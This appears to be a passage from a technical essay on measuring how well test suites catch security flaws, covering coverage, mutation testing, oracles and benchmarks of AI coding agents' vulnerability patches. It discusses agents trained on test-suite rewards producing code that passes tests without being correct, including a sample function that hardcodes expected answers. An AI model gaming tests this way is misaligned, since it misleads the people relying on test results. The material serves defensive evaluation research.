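In a follow-up, *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation: bugs are rare, so luck plays a large part in how many each fuzzer finds. They split the programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.37 when they ranked by bugs found, but 0.84 when they ranked by coverage. Coverage on one half also predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did, at 0.63. On a different benchmark, into which researchers had put 138 known bugs,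 coverage and bug counts predicted about equally well.

So coverage is a reasonable way to choose between fuzzers, but it doesn't measure how many bugs remain in a program. Within the first 15 minutes of the 2022 experiment, the fuzzers had reached most of the branches they would ever cover, but they kept finding bugs for hours afterwards. The experiment also counted only errors that a crash or memory-error detector could recognize. A fuzzer could cover all of the insecure `read_upload`, and even retrieve the settings file, without setting off such a detector, because reading the wrong file is not a memory error.

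### What low coverage is good for

The best argument for measuring coverage is that a test cannot catch a mistake in code it never runs. If the lines that handle expired passwords have 0% coverage, the tests never run them, and the report shows exactly where they are. Inozemtseva and Holmes also recommend using coverage to find untested code. However, high coverage is only weak evidence that the tests have no gaps.

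Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Under DO-178C, engineers derive their tests from the written requirements, and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. The coverage requirement is stricter for software whose failure could do more harm. The most critical level, where a failure could be catastrophic, needs full MC/DC, the next level down needs branch coverage, and the level below that needs statement coverage.

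If some code did not run, the engineers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test, or the requirements may be incomplete. If the code serves no purpose, they remove it. If it belongs to a feature that this aircraft doesn't use, they must show that it cannot run by accident. The goal is to find code that doesn't implement any tested requirement, so adding a test merely to execute the line would defeat that goal.

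The opposite problem is a requirement that the code fails to implement, which tests written from the requirements have to catch. If "never return a file from outside the uploads folder" were a written requirement, engineers would have to test it, and the insecure `read_upload` would probably fail despite its perfect coverage. If nobody had written the requirement down, the coverage analysis would not reveal the omission. DO-178C states that meeting its objectives does not imply any particular failure rate, and a separate standard, DO-326A, deals with deliberate attacks.

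Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that requiring MC/DC, as the earlier version of the standard also did, may add cost without improving quality. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they studied random samples of existing tests rather than tests derived from requirements, and their strictest coverage measure was related to MC/DC but required every combination of conditions.

### Coverage of the suites that check agents' work

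The tests run on agent-written code usually fall far short of this standard. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that five coding agents had submitted to real projects, and could measure coverage for 213 merged changes in Java and 1,664 in Python. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had added in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In almost two thirds of the Python changes, they ran none of the added lines.

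Agents often wrote tests, but these raised the coverage of the new code in only 35.9% of the Java changes that included tests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Error-handling code had the lowest coverage. Tests did not cover 67.5% of new statements that raise an error in Java, and 82.3% in Python. This is worrying for security because a security check often ends in such a statement, like the line in the secure `read_upload` that rejects an outside path.

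These figures describe everyday project suites. Suites that grade agents probably do better, since a task normally needs at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real Java projects, the developers' tests ran about 80% of the lines in the methods they targeted. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added 1,014 tests to 211 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. This raised line coverage around the human fixes by 10.8 percentage points, so the original suites had left at least that much of the code unrun. But running more lines may not reject many more wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tests aimed at uncovered code raised the number of tasks with a newly rejected patch only from 190 to 198 out of 500.

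Coverage also depends on whose patch is measured. Li and colleagues discuss a task that involved changing the output format of `escape`, a function in the website framework Django. The human fix also updated `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links and has to reverse the escaping. The agent Trae changed only `escape`, and its patch passed because the developers' test checked nothing else. A coverage report on Trae's patch would show no gap, since the test runs the code that Trae changed, but a report on the human fix would show that no test runs the new code in `urlize`.

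Developers who build training tasks could therefore look for omissions by measuring coverage on the reference patch, but this can help only if the patch contains the code an agent might leave out. In the SusVibes tasks, the original human code was vulnerable, so the necessary check may be missing from both the human's code and the agent's. In that case, neither coverage report would show a gap.

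## What does mutation testing show about the flaws a suite misses?

Coverage records which lines the tests run, but a test can run a line without checking that it does the right thing. A mutation testing tool looks for these gaps by making many copies of a program, each with one small change meant to break it, and running the test suite on every copy. If the suite still passes after the tool deletes a security check, nobody can rely on that suite to detect when a programmer or a coding agent leaves the check out.

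DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed mutation testing in the 1970s. Developers use it to find weak spots in their tests, and researchers use it to grade fuzzers and strengthen benchmarks for coding agents.

### From mutants to a score

The procedure has five steps.

1. Start with a program that passes its test suite.
2. Apply mutation operators, which are rules for small edits such as "replace `<` with `<=`" or "delete a statement". Each edit produces one mutant. Discard any that don't compile.
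3. Run the suite on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.
4. Look among the survivors for equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program on every input. No test could kill these, so remove them.
5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number that remain. The result is the mutation score.

A test can run the changed line without killing the mutant. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) lists four conditions for a kill: the test must reach the change, the change must alter the program's internal state, the altered state must affect the output, and the oracle must check the affected part of the output.

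Step 4 is the hardest to automate, because no procedure can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent to the original. Researchers with thousands of mutants often treat a mutant as equivalent if none of the available tests kills it, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did. This shortcut is risky in a security audit, because it discards every flaw that no test catches.

### Mutating the two versions of read_upload

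The secure version of `read_upload` resolves the requested path, checks that it is inside the uploads folder, and only then opens the file. The table shows five possible mutants of this function. The middle column gives the result for the three original tests, which read two ordinary files and request a missing one. The last column gives the result when these are combined with the test that requests `../settings.ini` and expects the missing-file error.

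| Change to the secure version | Three original tests | With the added test |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `!=` with `==` in the path check | Killed | Killed |
| Open the file in text mode instead of binary | Killed | Killed |
| Delete the path check | Survives | Killed |
| Delete the `realpath` that resolves the requested path | Survives | Killed |
| Swap `root` and `path` in the list given to `commonpath` | Survives | Survives |

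The swap is an equivalent mutant, because two paths have the same common folder in either order. The original tests kill two of the remaining four mutants, for a score of 50%.

The other two survivors are real security holes. With the check deleted, `../settings.ini` returns the application's settings. Without `realpath`, the program compares the unresolved path `/srv/app/uploads/../settings.ini` with the folder `/srv/app/uploads`. The path appears to be inside the folder, so the function opens it. Neither change affects an ordinary file name, which is why the original tests pass. A developer who looked at these survivors would learn that no test covers names leading outside the folder, and could add one. (The new test works only if a settings file exists in the test environment. Otherwise the mutants raise the missing-file error too, and survive.)

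An auditor who had only the three original tests and used the shortcut for equivalent mutants would have dismissed both holes as harmless and reported a score of 100%.

In the insecure version, a tool might swap the arguments of `join`, open the file in text mode, or delete the `return`. The test that reads `report.txt` kills all three mutants, so the original suite scores 100%. The insecure code has no path check to delete, so none of these mutants reveals that the check is missing. As with coverage, the same tests score higher on the insecure program than on the secure one.

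A security audit by mutation has to start from a secure reference program, because mutating the agent's own code can show that the tests are sensitive to what the agent wrote, but not that they would detect a missing protection. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (Ennahbaoui and El Hajji, 2013) defines security mutants as variants of a reference application with some protection weakened or removed. It proposes operators that delete the code for checking user input or access rights. The mutants are for evaluating penetration tests, in which a team deliberately attacks a system. When such an attack fails, the system may be secure or the attack may be poor, and trying the same attack on a weakened copy helps to tell which.

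In a training pipeline, the natural reference is the human fix that comes with each task, but this works only if the fix is secure. In tasks like those in SusVibes, the original human code was vulnerable, so an auditor would first have to write a secure solution.

Even a perfect score on mutants of a secure reference does not rule out other flaws. The suite with the added test kills all four non-equivalent mutants in the table but still accepts the faulty repair that deletes only the first `../` from a name.

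### Why would small edits stand for real bugs?

Real bugs are often more complicated than a swapped operator. Bartocci and colleagues give the two assumptions that testers use to connect mutants with real bugs. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct programs whose errors are mostly small. The coupling effect holds that tests that catch all the simple errors in a program will also catch a high percentage of the complex ones.

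Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked the coupling effect against 357 real bugs from five Java programs. For each bug, they compared a suite that missed it with a suite that caught it because of one new or improved test. They generated mutants of the repaired program and counted the bug as coupled to a mutant if the rest of the suite had missed that mutant but the test that exposed the bug killed it. In such cases, a tester who had worked through the surviving mutants beforehand might have written a test that caught the bug.

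One study used 230,000 mutants, or about 640 per bug. For 73% of the bugs, a new test that detected the bug also killed at least one mutant that the original tests had missed, but usually very few. Some of the new tests ran no additional code, so coverage could not have suggested them. Those tests killed only two additional mutants on average, and 40% killed none. The informative survivors can therefore be hard to pick out among so many mutants.

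For the 95 bugs with no coupled mutant, Just and colleagues looked for the reason by hand.

| Reason | Bugs |
|---|---|
| An existing operator needs strengthening, for example to delete `return` statements | 25 |
| A new operator would be needed | 7 |
| No suitable operator exists | 63 |

Several of these bugs resemble security flaws. JFreeChart, a charting library, put tooltip text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without converting characters that a browser would treat as code. An attacker who controls such text can use this kind of omission to run a script in another person's browser. Just and colleagues suggest a new mutation operator that removes calls like the missing escaping call.

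A different JFreeChart bug is harder to imitate with a mutant. The program had a method that safely handled missing data, but one piece of code bypassed it and read the data directly. Other tests already killed every mutant inside the safe method, so the test that exposed the bug killed no additional mutants. Access checks can fail in the same way. A suite might kill every mutant of `may_read`, the function that decides who may read a file, while a new page calls `read_upload` without calling `may_read`.

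Of the 63 bugs with no suitable operator, 37 came from a wrong algorithm that the developers had to rewrite or modify. The competent programmer hypothesis described those 37 bugs poorly.

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) used a stricter measure and found a lower figure. It graded how strongly 32,002 mutants were coupled to 144 real bugs. About half of the bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a bug.

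Every suite in the comparison missed its bug until someone added or improved a test, so the 73% is not the share of bugs that a suite catches. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody could reproduce with a test, so it provides little evidence about flaws that developers never thought to look for.

### Does a higher score mean a better suite?

Bigger suites kill more mutants and catch more bugs, so differences in size could make mutation scores seem more closely related to bug detection than they are. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, examined this with 231 bugs in Java programs and 68 in C programs. For each bug, they drew thousands of random suites from a large pool of tests and recorded each suite's mutation score and whether it caught the bug. The correlation was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied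 in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of the same size.

Chen and colleagues' objection to holding size fixed applies here too, but Papadakis and colleagues also made a more practical comparison. They compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. For 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs, the high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to catch the bug. The average improvement was 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. For the other 102 bugs, there was no significant benefit.

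In their view, the correlation is weak because most mutants are unrelated to any given bug. For most bugs, at least one mutant failed nearly the same tests, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the bug. A suite's score therefore depends mainly on mutants unrelated to the bug that matters.

This makes the list of surviving mutants more useful than the percentage. In a program with a thousand mutants, a surviving mutant that deletes the path check in `read_upload` would lower the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a developer who read its entry in the list would see the problem immediately.

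### Making mutants that resemble vulnerabilities

Standard mutation operators seldom produce a security hole, because many of them change arithmetic, comparisons or constants, and vulnerabilities often involve other kinds of changes. To prevent SQL injection, for example, a program sends the user's text to the database separately from the command. The vulnerable version combines both into a single string. Changing a plus sign or a number doesn't turn the safe version into the vulnerable one.

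*Towards Security-aware Mutation Testing* (Loise, Devroey and colleagues, 2017) presents mutation operators based on known vulnerability patterns. A tool can use these operators to deliberately insert recognizable weaknesses into code. However, someone has to analyze each type of weakness by hand, and the mutants represent only the types already described.

These operators also need suitable code to change. In *MuSe*, Iuliano, Carangelo and colleagues (2026) built six security operators for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, and applied them to 47,398 real contracts. One operator weakens the check on who may perform a privileged action, so that a malicious contract could exploit a legitimate user's request. It could alter only 68% of the contracts, because it requires an existing ownership check of a particular form. Across all six operators, the share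 ranged from 0.23% to 71.5%. A contract with no ownership check yields no mutant with a weakened one, just as the insecure `read_upload`, which has no path check, yields no mutant with that check deleted.

A language model can suggest changes without a hand-written list of weaknesses. In *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) tried this on 45 vulnerabilities in Java projects. They hid one piece of the repaired code at a time, such as a variable name or an operator, and had the model CodeBERT propose replacements, which produced 16,409 mutants. They then ran each project's tests, which included at least one that exposed its vulnerability. They counted a mutant as mimicking a vulnerability if it failed exactly the same tests as the vulnerable code.

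| Result | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants that mimic the project's vulnerability | 646 of 16,409 mutants | 3.9% |
| Vulnerabilities that at least one mutant mimics | 25 of 45 vulnerabilities | 55.6% |
| Vulnerabilities that share at least one failing test with a mutant | 40 of 45 vulnerabilities | 88.9% |

One of the successes resembles `read_upload`. A program built a web address from text supplied by a caller, and an attacker could use `..` in that text to reach restricted resources. The fix checked the finished address and raised an error if it found `.` or `..`. A mutant made the check examine the parameter's name instead of the address, so it no longer stopped the attack.

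Nearly half of the 646 mimicking mutants came from a single project, and no mutant mimicked 20 of the vulnerabilities. Mutants mimicked two of the three vulnerabilities labeled as path traversal, but only five of 502 mutants did so. Most of the vulnerabilities had only one test that exposed them, so a mutant counted as mimicking one of these if it failed that test and no other. Such a mutant might still respond differently from the vulnerable code to an attack that the test did not include.

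Since mutants that mimic a vulnerability are so rare, Garg and colleagues trained a second model to find them without running any tests. It found about half of them, and 80% of the mutants it selected did mimic a vulnerability. This could reduce the work of an audit, but an auditor who looked only at the model's selections would miss the other half.

Engineers at Meta took a more targeted approach in 2025 and used mutation to guide how they generated tests for privacy faults. They wanted to strengthen the tests against one stated kind of harm, which makes a general score less important. A team could do the same for the uploads folder by asking for every plausible way to weaken its path check, then writing a test for each weakened version that the existing tests miss.

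### Counting only the kills that matter

A suite can also kill a security mutant for a reason unrelated to security. Suppose a mutant of the secure `read_upload` still rejects outside paths, but with a `PermissionError` instead of a `FileNotFoundError`. The test that sends `../settings.ini` expects the original error, so it fails and the suite kills the mutant, even though the mutant never returned a forbidden file.

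Bartocci and colleagues address this by tying the score to a stated property. A test kills a mutant only if the original program satisfies the property during the test and the mutant violates it. They applied the method to a model of a car's automatic transmission, where the property limited engine and vehicle speed. In several tests, the mutation changed the speeds but kept them within the limits. Ordinary mutation testing counts those as kills, but the property-based version does not. The denominator of the property-based score also excludes mutants that can never violate the property.

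Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, used a similar rule for systems in which several AI agents share a job. Each agent has rules about which tools it may and may not use, and which other agents it can pass a request to. In an airline's customer service system, for example, the agent that answers general questions must not use the tool that changes a passenger's seat. Kahani and Bagherzadeh mutated these rules, but not the underlying model, and ran tests on 1,084 mutants of ten workflows. Some mutants made a forbidden tool available. They counted a safety kill when a test led an agent to use a tool that the original rules prohibited.

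They compared three small suites with a full suite that tries to trigger every prohibited tool call. The small suites imitated a developer's quick checks, a random sample of tests, and a benchmark of task completion. Of the 177 mutants that a safety kill could catch, the quick checks killed 56%, the random sample 40%, and the benchmark suite 50%. When any change in how the agents used tools or passed on requests counted as a kill, the quick checks killed 72% of 983 mutants.

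The gap has the same cause as the missing test for `read_upload`. An agent that receives a normal request seldom tries a forbidden action, even after a mutant has made it possible. To catch the fault reliably, a test has to include a request that the agent should refuse.

The percentages depend on how Kahani and Bagherzadeh set up the comparison. They built the small suites by simple rules to stand in for common practice, rather than collecting them from working projects. The full suite scores 100% because the 177 mutants are those that its tests can kill, so a permission fault that it missed would not be counted. The experiment also used one fairly small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and another model might attempt forbidden actions more or less often.

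### Why a mutation score is not a detection fraction

Deciding whether to trust a test suite calls for its detection fraction, the probability that the suite fails when the code contains a vulnerability of a given kind. A mutation score is the proportion of a particular set of mutants that the suite kills. The two would match if the suite were as likely to fail on a random mutant as on a random vulnerability of that kind, but the evidence gives no reason to expect this.

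In the data from Garg and colleagues, a mutation score could change little even if the tests stopped detecting every vulnerability. By definition, a mutant that mimics a vulnerability fails only the tests that expose that vulnerability. Without those tests, the vulnerability and all of its mimicking mutants would go undetected. If this happened in all 45 projects, the 646 mimicking mutants would survive, which would lower a score calculated over all 16,409 mutants by only 3.9 percentage points. The share of the 45 vulnerabilities detected would fall from 100% to zero.

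The figures of 55.6% and 88.9% measure how often a tool could produce something resembling a known vulnerability in projects that already had a test for it, so they are not detection fractions either. The workflow study comes closer because it measures how often ordinary suites miss a dangerous change, but researchers chose the changes and applied them to permission rules. None of these samples represents the vulnerabilities that coding agents introduce. Estimating a detection fraction for those would require insecure programs written by agents and test suites written without knowledge of the flaws.

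### Are coding agents "competent programmers"?

Mutation testing assumes that programmers write programs that are close to correct. That assumption may not hold for a model trained on a test-suite reward, because the training favors any program that passes, however far it is from a correct one.

```python
def read_upload(name):
    files = {"report.txt": b"quarterly figures",
             "my notes.txt": b"draft"}
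    if name not in files:
        raise FileNotFoundError(name)
    return files[name]
```

This function never opens a file. It passes the three original tests and the one that sends `../settings.ini`, although that suite killed every non-equivalent mutant in the earlier table. No small edit to the secure version would produce this function, so the mutation results did not reveal that the suite would accept it. An agent that cannot see the tests would have trouble copying the expected answers like this, but it could still learn less obvious habits that tend to help code pass tests.

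Selecting for code that passes creates a further problem, even if the agent's first draft contains only small errors. Suppose a suite kills 95% of the mutants of a secure reference and also catches 95% of the agent's mistakes. The agent corrects its code until everything passes, or training gives failed attempts no reward. All the flaws left in the accepted code then come from the 5% that the suite missed. A better suite lets fewer flaws through, but its score doesn't describe the ones that get past it. Human programmers also fix their code until the tests pass, so the difference is one of degree. Training repeats the process over a vast number of attempts and makes behavior that passes more likely each time.

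However, language models learn to program largely from human code, so many of their mistakes are probably familiar ones. The insecure `read_upload`, for example, is an obvious solution that a person might write, and it behaves much like the secure version with the path check deleted. For omissions like this, mutants of a secure reference are a realistic test of the suite, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

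The studies of real bugs described here used human developers' mistakes, so they don't show how often agents make the same kinds of mistakes. Researchers could find out by repeating Just and colleagues' experiment with wrong patches from trained agents. They would mutate a correct solution to each task, write a test that exposes the agent's error, and check whether that test also kills a mutant that the original suite missed. Comparing agents before and after training on a test-suite reward would show whether the training makes their errors harder to represent with mutants.

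## How does a test know that a behaviour is insecure?

Even a test that carries out a successful attack can pass. Suppose a programmer adds this one to the suite for `read_upload`.

```python
def test_path_outside_folder():
    assert len(read_upload("../settings.ini")) > 0
```

The test sends a traversal path but checks only that some text came back. It therefore passes on the insecure version, which returns the application's settings, and fails on the secure version, which raises the missing-file error. A tool that writes tests by recording what the current program does could easily produce a test like this.

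A test can have a well-chosen input but the wrong oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. The paper surveys attempts to solve this problem and argues that researchers have paid it much less attention than other parts of test automation, such as generating inputs.

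Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle causes false accepts and an incomplete one causes false rejects; the test above causes both. *State Field Coverage* (2025) makes a related distinction between oracles that misrepresent what the developers intended and oracles too weak to reveal many faults.

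### An oracle that looks for the harm

The earlier traversal test expects a `FileNotFoundError`, so it also rejects secure code that raises a `PermissionError`. A more tolerant test checks for the forbidden effect itself. A setup step writes a distinctive marker into the settings file before the next test runs.

```python
def test_settings_do_not_leak():
    try:
        result = read_upload("../settings.ini")
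    except OSError:
        return
    assert b"marker-48151" not in result
```

The test passes on either error because both are types of `OSError`, and it fails if the program returns the marker. It would still miss a program that returned the settings in compressed form.

This test would also pass the insecure version if the setup step failed and left no settings file, because that version would then raise an error too. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) guards against such mistakes by giving each attack three possible outcomes: reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Build failures, timeouts and missing test programs, which could otherwise look like successful repairs, count as inconclusive. The system also accepts an attack as a test only after the attack has worked on the vulnerable program.

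### Where can the verdict come from?

Barr and colleagues divide oracles into four kinds.

| Kind | Source of the verdict | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A precise statement of what the program should do | A table of which users may read which records |
| Derived | Another version of the program, its documentation, or a relation between runs | Adding a private document must not change a stranger's search results |
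| Implicit | General knowledge that certain behavior is nearly always wrong | A detector reports that the program read past the end of a block of memory |
| Human | A person's judgment | A tester notices another customer's address on an invoice page |

Implicit oracles are the easiest to use because they don't require knowing what the program is for. Reading past the end of a block of memory is an error in a photo viewer and in a database, whatever the input. A fuzzer can therefore test a program on millions of inputs without knowing the correct output for any of them. But Barr and colleagues point out that even a crash can be acceptable in a system designed to find crashes.

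These oracles miss any attack that leaves the program running normally, such as the path traversal in `read_upload`. Iranmanesh and colleagues also list injection and authorization flaws among the weaknesses that don't cause crashes.

To detect authorization flaws, the oracle needs a policy. Suppose a web application shows invoice 1042 to a user called Dana. This is correct if Dana works for the company that received the invoice, but a data breach if she works for a competitor. The output is the same in both cases, so someone has to write down who may see which invoice.

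Once the policy exists, checking it can be easy. A test could log in as each of 20 users, request each of 50 invoices, and compare the 1,000 results with a table of permissions. Deciding what belongs in the table and keeping it up to date is harder. Language models can help turn known vulnerabilities into tests, and Wang and colleagues report that their generated security tests detected vulnerable code as well as human-written ones did. But a model can't infer from the code alone whether Dana's company is supposed to share invoices with its competitor.

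A human reviewer can apply rules that nobody has written down. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), expert review of security patches is usually reliable but takes too much work to keep up with modern vulnerability backlogs. It is therefore a poor fit for training, which can involve millions of attempts.

Derived oracles avoid some of this work by reusing existing information. The most common source is the previous version of the program, whose behavior is assumed to have been right. Comparing the two versions is a good way to catch accidental changes, but it can preserve a vulnerability. A tool that compared the secure `read_upload` with the insecure version it replaced would report the new error for `../settings.ini` as a regression.

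Other tools monitor a running program and infer rules that seem to hold for its variables. People then have to separate the real rules from the coincidences, and they often get this wrong. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that one such tool had inferred from Java programs.

### Checking a relation when the right answer is unknown

Sometimes a tester doesn't know the right output for any single input, but does know how the outputs of two runs should be related. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. Few people know the value of e to the power 0.3, but multiplying it by e to the power −0.3 must give 1. If the program's two answers don't multiply to 1, allowing for rounding, at least one of them is wrong.

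The relation doesn't have to be numerical. For example, a search for pages that contain either of two words should return at least as many results as a search for just one of them. A tester can check this without knowing what is on the web.

For `read_upload`, a useful relation is that changing the contents of a file outside the uploads folder must not change the result. The code below checks this for any name.

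```python
def outcome(name):
    try:
        return read_upload(name)
    except OSError as error:
        return type(error)

def check_name(name):
    SETTINGS.write_bytes(b"password=apple")
    before = outcome(name)
    SETTINGS.write_bytes(b"password=plum")
    assert outcome(name) == before
```

Both versions of `read_upload` pass with the name `report.txt`, because the report is the same in both runs. With `../settings.ini`, the secure version raises the same error twice and passes, but the insecure version returns two different passwords and fails. With `../../settings.ini`, the check also exposes the faulty repair that deletes only the first `../`. The tester doesn't have to specify what the function should return for any of these names.

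Clarkson and Schneider's work on hyperproperties uses the same idea of comparing two runs. The check still needs an input that reaches the flaw, which a random name almost never does, and the test would pass even with `/etc/passwd` as the input because it changes a different file. Someone also has to think of the relation, which Barr and colleagues report testers usually do by hand. They consider automating this step the biggest challenge for the method. Two correct runs of an unpredictable program may differ, so such programs need looser relations or a statistical comparison.

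### Which results reach an assertion?

An automatic tool can at least find code whose results no test checks. *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2011) proposed a stricter version of coverage, called checked coverage, which counts a statement only if it ran and also influenced a value that an assertion checked. The tool records a test run and works backward from each assertion. It marks the statements that computed the checked value, then the statements that supplied their inputs, along with the conditions that determined whether they ran.

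One test in Jaxen, a Java library, ran a parser on a series of valid inputs but checked nothing the parser returned, so the test would have passed even if the parser had returned garbage. The test's statement coverage of the parser was 83%, but its checked coverage was 0%. Across seven established Java projects, statement coverage averaged 67% and checked coverage 43%, although part of the difference arose because the tool could not trace some code.

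Schuler and Zeller also removed all the assertions from the projects' own tests. The stripped suites still killed 54% of the mutants that the originals had killed, and about 80% of those kills came from errors that the Java system itself raised. A respectable mutation score can therefore depend heavily on implicit oracles, which would not detect a deleted path check in `read_upload`.

Checked coverage is much better at finding missing assertions than weak ones. Adding one assertion to the Jaxen test, that the parser's result was not null, raised its checked coverage from 0% to 65%. The test at the start of this section, which checks only the length of the result, would give the insecure `read_upload` 100%, because every statement in the function affects that length. The measure also scores many good security tests too low. If a test sends an attack and passes when the expected error occurs,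 no assertion examines a value, so Schuler and Zeller's tool doesn't count the code that raised the error as checked.

*Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) compares checked coverage with the simpler approach of deleting one statement at a time and checking whether any test fails. Its example is a method that builds an XML tag, such as `<message>Hello, world!</message>`, with a test that checks only for the closing `</message>`. Every statement that ran influences the final text, so checked coverage finds no problem. But the test still passes if someone deletes the line that adds the content, or the check that rejects an empty tag name.

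On 30 Java classes, the statements that the deletion method flagged had a median mutation score of 0.32, compared with 0.76 for those that checked coverage flagged. The deletion method was therefore better at finding code where the tests would miss faults. It was also faster, taking a median of 20 seconds, compared with 273 for checked coverage.

### Four oracles for the same patch

Repairs of known vulnerabilities show how much a verdict can depend on the oracle, because researchers can apply several oracles to the same patch. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) applied four oracles to each patch an agent wrote for 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 open-source projects in C/C++, Go and Rust.

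| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Build | Whether the project still compiles |
| Proof-of-concept test | Whether a known attack still causes the crash, in any of ten runs |
| Existing regression tests | Whether the tests that the project already had still pass |
| Developers' tests | Whether the patch behaves as the developers intended on inputs close to the bug |

The developers' tests came from the project's own fix for the bug. Le and colleagues kept only bugs whose human fix added or substantially changed a test and passed all four checks. They then ran three of Anthropic's models in the same agent software. Each model received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the attack.

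| Model | Passed the proof of concept | Passed the regression tests | Passed the developers' tests | Failed the developers' tests after passing the proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

Opus 4.7's success rate was about 30 percentage points lower when measured with the developers' tests than with the proof of concept alone. An evaluator who used only the proof of concept would think that the model had nearly solved the task.

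The existing regression tests are the closest of the four to an ordinary functional suite, and they were the least informative about security. With Sonnet 4.0, 109 patches passed them but only 87 stopped the proof-of-concept attack, so at least 22 passed every existing test without stopping it. The projects had shipped the bugs with those tests in place, so a patch that changed nothing would probably have passed too.

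In a further experiment, Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 the attack code for the 62 Go bugs. The number of patches that passed the proof of concept rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Having the attack code helped the model block that attack much more than it helped the model match the developers' fix. Each setting was run only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but the difference between these two increases is large.

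### Does failing the developers' tests mean that the code is still vulnerable?

Le and colleagues conclude that models are improving faster at suppressing symptoms than at writing patches that satisfy developers. Their main example shows why this doesn't mean that 33 of the patches from Opus 4.7 left a security hole open.

The example is a bug in `range()`, a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. The function used a faulty calculation to decide whether both endpoints were text. With some mixtures of types, it treated a non-text value as text and crashed. The developers replaced the calculation with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch, which raises an error just before the dangerous line if either endpoint is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests.

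But PHP deliberately allows calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, in which one endpoint is a number and the other is text that contains a number. The developers' patch returns the right list, and the defensive patch raises an error. The developers' test checks this call, so the defensive patch fails the test. It breaks a legitimate feature, but an attacker can no longer use the original bug to crash the program.

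A patch that fails the developers' tests might therefore leave an attack open, reject valid input, or just differ from the developers' fix in some detail that the tests check. The 32.7% includes all three cases, so it measures how often patches fall short of what the developers intended, and is an upper limit on how often the tests caught a remaining vulnerability.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested separately for the two main kinds of failure, insecure patches and broken functionality, in 213 repair tasks for C and C++ programs. The security check used fuzzing to find more inputs that triggered the original crash, and required the patched program not to crash on any of them. The functionality check ran the project's unit tests and required the program to give the same output on harmless inputs as a version with a carefully reviewed reference patch.

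OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks. Its patches passed the security check in 81.7% of tasks, the check of legitimate behavior in 70.9%, and both in 59.2%. In 15.5% of tasks, the patch stopped the original crash but the program still crashed on a related input. In another 22.5%, the patch passed the security check but changed legitimate behavior, as the defensive PHP patch did. This second group made up more than half of the patches that stopped the original crash but failed at least one of the two checks. For Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the first kind of failure was slightly more common, with 22.1% still crashing and 18.8% only breaking legitimate behavior.

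These tasks were harder than usual because Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. One patch in their earlier tests, for the programming language mruby, failed in both ways. The compiler arranged a function's arguments incorrectly, which later caused a crash in a text operation. The agent added a check where the crash happened but didn't fix the compiler. A similar operation on arrays still read memory it shouldn't, and some text operations now silently used the wrong arguments.

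### Does passing them mean that the code is secure?

Developers' tests can be good evidence that a patch does what the developers' own patch does. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 Python vulnerabilities for which the developers had written a security test. It accepted a test only if its assertions checked security behaviour, such as rejecting a malicious input, rather than just confirming that a new feature works. Six AI systems produced 119 patches that passed these tests. Fifteen of them failed the projects' other tests, in some cases perhaps because those tests were brittle. Reviewers judged 98 of the remaining 104 equivalent to the developers' fix. The other six patches left out conditions that the developers had handled but no test exercised.

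The 94% agreement is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the systems were told which lines the developers had changed. The standard for agreement is also the developers' fix, which can be wrong.

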